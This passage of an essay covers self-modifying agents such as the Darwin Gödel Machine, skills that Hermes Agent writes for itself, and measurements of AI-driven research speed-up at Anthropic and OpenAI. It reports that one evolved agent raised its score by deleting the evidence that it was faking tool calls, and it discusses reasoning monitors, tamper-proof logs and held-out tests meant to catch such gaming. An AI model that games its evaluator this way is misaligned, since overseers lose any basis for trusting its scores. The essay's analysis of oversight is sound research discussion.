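Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune (who later co-wrote the DGM paper) and Joel Lehman anticipated some of these difficulties in *Open questions in creating safe open-ended AI* (2020), which describes a tension between control and creativity. Open-ended systems are useful because they find things their designers didn't think of, but this also means the designers can't check those things in advance. The DGM's marker edit was one such unforeseen solution, and the successful jumping robot in the hyperagents experiment was another.

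Sheth and colleagues (2025) emphasise that open-ended AI may be unpredictable and misaligned. Zhang and colleagues cite them for the concern that repeated self-modification could make a system's internal logic too complicated for people to understand and control. The DGM hasn't reached that point because people can still read its edits, but this gets harder as each version builds on the last.

Shao and colleagues suggest that developers of deployed agents run all agent-written code in a sandbox, scan new tools, keep a tamper-proof log of self-modifications, and practise restoring earlier versions. Every change would have to pass safety tests before taking effect, and a person would review any attempt to change the agent's goals or safety rules. They describe these measures as necessary but not sufficient. Their own results support this caution, because none of the simple fixes restored an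 agent to its original level of safety in the cases where that level was known.

Das and colleagues also propose monitoring the reasoning that agents write out before they act. In their tests, the updated agents reasoned about safety differently from their unchanged counterparts, and a monitor that read the reasoning reduced unsafe behaviour with few false alarms. Such monitoring could catch a harmful use of a harmless-looking skill, which a review of the library would miss. It works only if the written reasoning reflects what the agent is about to do.

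Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system like the DGM could use self-modification to discover better safeguards, or to make itself easier to understand, if its evaluation rewarded those qualities. They also raise the possibility of including a part that the system cannot modify, which could evaluate the rest and halt it.

The hallucination experiment was a small trial of the idea, and it supported both hopes and doubts. Agent 96 faked fewer tool calls, though no one had told it how to fix the problem. Agent 114 scored higher by removing the evidence that it was faking them. If Zhang and colleagues had released the highest-scoring agent, they would have released one that still faked its tool calls.

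Even if agents cannot modify the evaluator, it would also need evidence that they cannot modify. Researchers could repeat the experiment with the sandbox recording every tool call where the agents' code cannot alter the record, then compare the winning agents with those from the original design. They could also keep a second set of tests that never influences which agents the system builds on. If scores kept rising on the first set but stayed flat on the second, the system would be learning to satisfy its evaluator without becoming safer.

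## Self-written skills and self-improvement in deployed systems

Agents that people use at work also keep notes and procedures between sessions, and many of these come from users. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, and users can write rules for Cursor's agent. Usually, a user notices a recurring mistake and writes down how to avoid it. Some newer agents also do this themselves.

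### An agent that saves skills without asking

Hermes Agent is an open-source agent from Nous Research. According to the company's *Skills System* documentation, the agent's system prompt includes an instruction to save any nontrivial workflow as a skill. The agent usually does this after working out a multi-step procedure, getting past an error or being corrected by the user. A background review after the agent replies can also add or change skills. By default, Hermes saves new skills and changes without asking for approval.

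Suppose Hermes discovers that a program's tests pass only while a certain database is running. It can record that the tests need the database in its memory, which holds small facts that should always be in the context window. It can also write a skill, a longer procedure that it loads only when relevant, with steps to start the database, check that it responds, and then run the tests. Nous Research wants skills to contain general rules with short reasons, and no dates or stories about what went wrong. The skill should therefore include a warning that the tests fail without the database, but not an account of how the agent discovered this.

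The software checks the form of a new skill and warns the agent about problems, such as a main file longer than about 24,000 characters or text that reads like a log of incidents, but it never blocks the save. A separate setting scans agent-written skills for dangerous patterns. None of these checks measures whether the skill improves the agent's performance. Without such a test, SELM's library lost all of its benefit.

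Hermes has an optional approval gate that holds every new, changed or deleted skill until a person has reviewed the change and accepted or rejected it. Nous Research suggests the gate for secure environments and for small models that misjudge what they have learned. The gate is off by default, so an agent's instructions can change without anyone reading them.

Hermes is stricter with skills from elsewhere. It scans everything a user installs from a public collection, and it ignores the skills in a downloaded code project until the user says the project is trustworthy. It rescans those skills whenever their content changes. These checks make sense as a defence against attackers, but Shao and colleagues found that tools that agents had written themselves often did damage when the agents reused them. Nous Research also warns that Hermes can edit skills in a folder shared with other tools if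 it has write permission. One agent's mistaken lesson could then reach agents that never had the experience behind it.

Hermes directs its own learning only in part. Users supply the tasks, Nous Research wrote the instruction to save what is worth repeating, and the model decides what qualifies. Users can also request a skill by giving the agent a set of documents or a whole book. The agent then writes a short file with the central ideas and an index, and a separate file for each chapter or topic. The result is close to the textbook in Byrnes's thought experiment about linear algebra, except that the agent has reorganised the material for its own use.

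### How skill collections grow outside the laboratory

Nous Research evidently expects its Hermes agent to accumulate skills. CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills* describes a component called the Curator, which tracks how often the agent uses each skill it has written, archives stale ones and suggests merging others. Nous Research advertises that Hermes comes with more than 40 skills, and users can install others from public collections. One collection offers about 480 skills for scientific work, and another has more than 200, each explaining how to operate a single website.

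The million open-source skills that Liu and colleagues gathered for SkillsVote show how quickly people and agents can produce such files. They found many of the skills redundant, uneven in quality or dependent on a particular set-up. To test whether public skills help, they chose 10,000 of them and gave three OpenAI models 89 difficult command-line tasks. Before each task, a separate step searched the library and picked a few skills. For comparison, they built another library from records of agents working on a related benchmark. The table shows the average share of tasks solved over five runs.

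| Model | No skills | Selected public skills | Skills drawn from earlier agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.1% | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 51.7% | 55.7% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 78.1% | 81.2% |

Public skills helped the two weaker models and slightly hurt the strongest, GPT-5.5. Its overall score fell by 1.7 points, only about one and a half tasks, but on the 30 hardest tasks it fell from 72.1% to 62.1%. Skills drawn from agents' own work did better than public skills with every model, though they added little to GPT-5.5's score. A stronger model may need the instructions less and still be misled by them, as with the skills that SkillForge's agent outgrew.

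These are benchmark results, and there are few public figures on how often agents reuse their skills in ordinary work. It would be useful to know what share of agent-written skills an agent ever loads again, and whether it then finishes the task faster than it finished similar tasks before. Hermes users could supply the reuse figures, since the Curator already tracks use. Until someone collects such data, the size of a skill collection mainly shows that skills are easy to write.

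### What AI companies say about agents that build AI

Agents at AI companies also help build the models that will replace them. Their contributions affect the next model's weights, although staff run the training. One of Byrnes's readers suggested treating a company's successive models as a single learner, and company data are the closest thing to evidence about how fast that learner improves.

In September 2026 Anthropic published three measures of its own work: how much of its AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public needs more information while governments and companies consider slowing development.

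The first measure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and collaborated on or led more than 90%. Claude did not reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

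*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic arrived at these figures. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude then investigated how the work in these categories is done, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

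Anthropic therefore chose the tasks, and Claude graded Claude's contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges this and says no standard method exists. A lenient grader would probably have been lenient about February too, so leniency alone doesn't explain the rise. But the line between close direction and supervision is unclear, and a modest change in how closely staff watch their agents could move many categories across it at once. Anthropic could check the grades by asking the people who did a random sample of the tasks to rate them without seeing Claude's ratings.

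Most of the supervision is automated. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. An automatic monitor checks each action before it happens, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people see about 50. The person who set a task may read its result carefully, but no one looks at most of the steps that led to it.

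People still choose most of the goals. Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can often work out the method for a vaguely described problem and can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but is far worse than they are at choosing what to work on. Anthropic's agents are like Voyager with its automatic curriculum replaced by human researchers.

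OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI based this judgement on its own measurements and said that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 that can make progress on deep learning and alignment.

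### How much faster the work is going

A company can hand over a quarter of its work and gain little speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If the 64% on which Claude collaborates also took half as long, it would go about 2.4 times as fast. We can't tell from the index alone which estimate is closer, even if its percentages measure working time. The slowest remaining step limits the overall speed, and The Decoder notes in its account of the June essay that at Anthropic this step had already become human code review.

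In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The two claims differ because progress can slow down even while AI speeds up research.

Suppose each new model makes research 1.3 times as fast as before, but each successor takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. If the first model took 12 months, the next takes 13.8 and the one after that 16. AI speeds up research in every round, but progress still slows. If each successor takes only 1.2 times as much research, the times fall from 12 months to 11.1 and then 10.2, so progress accelerates. Acceleration continues only if research speed grows by a larger factor than the research required, and both factors are hard to measure.

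In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the first detailed outside assessment of how fast an AI company was improving its models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined data on unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers the estimate very uncertain and thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

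The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR says the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

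METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. On a simple reading, AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. The guess is much weaker than the benchmark trend because it depends on judging what Anthropic's staff would have achieved without their models.

The staff's own estimates help little. In informal polls, users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because respondents put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity gains don't translate directly into company gains. METR (2026) had earlier criticized an Anthropic survey for its small sample and for the way the company framed the questions. Even if the figure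 of 12 were accurate, a company that still did 45% of its work at the old speed would be only about twice as fast overall.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued, reasonably, that the details could help other companies go faster.

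METR compared the redacted and private versions of Anthropic's August report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the speed-up just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore a defensible statement of the central estimate, but it didn't tell readers how close that estimate was to 2.

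The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment as a sign that AI systems could be building their successors without human help in less than a year if the trend continues. This fits METR's finding that no bottleneck would stop progress in the next twelve months, but METR isn't confident in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks. Anthropic removed the analysis of the bottlenecks from the public version. A single doubling could also come from a one-time gain, as staff learned to give their agents work that earlier models couldn't do. The doubling is still evidence against lower forecasts, such as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's prediction of a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

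All these estimates compare Anthropic with its own past, because there is no version of the company working without Claude to compare it with. METR considers it possible that progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster than it should. The benchmarks also favour tasks whose results are easy to check, and gains on these tasks may exceed gains in judgement.

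Companies could get better evidence by randomly assigning some research tasks to the model of a year ago and the rest to the current one, then comparing how long they take. This would show how much the newer model speeds up individual tasks, but not the delays that arise when thousands of faster tasks wait for the same computers or reviewers. To measure those delays, a company would have to keep whole teams on the older model for months, which none has much reason to do. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, notes that the public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

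No published measure tracks whether a person or an AI agent proposed the research question. Anthropic's researchers told METR that progress comes mainly from AI assisting people, with signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. A company could label each new project by whether a person or an agent proposed it, then a year later have staff who don't know the labels judge which projects were worth doing. If agents' proposals became more common and were judged as worthwhile as people's, the agents would have begun to direct the research as well as carry it out.
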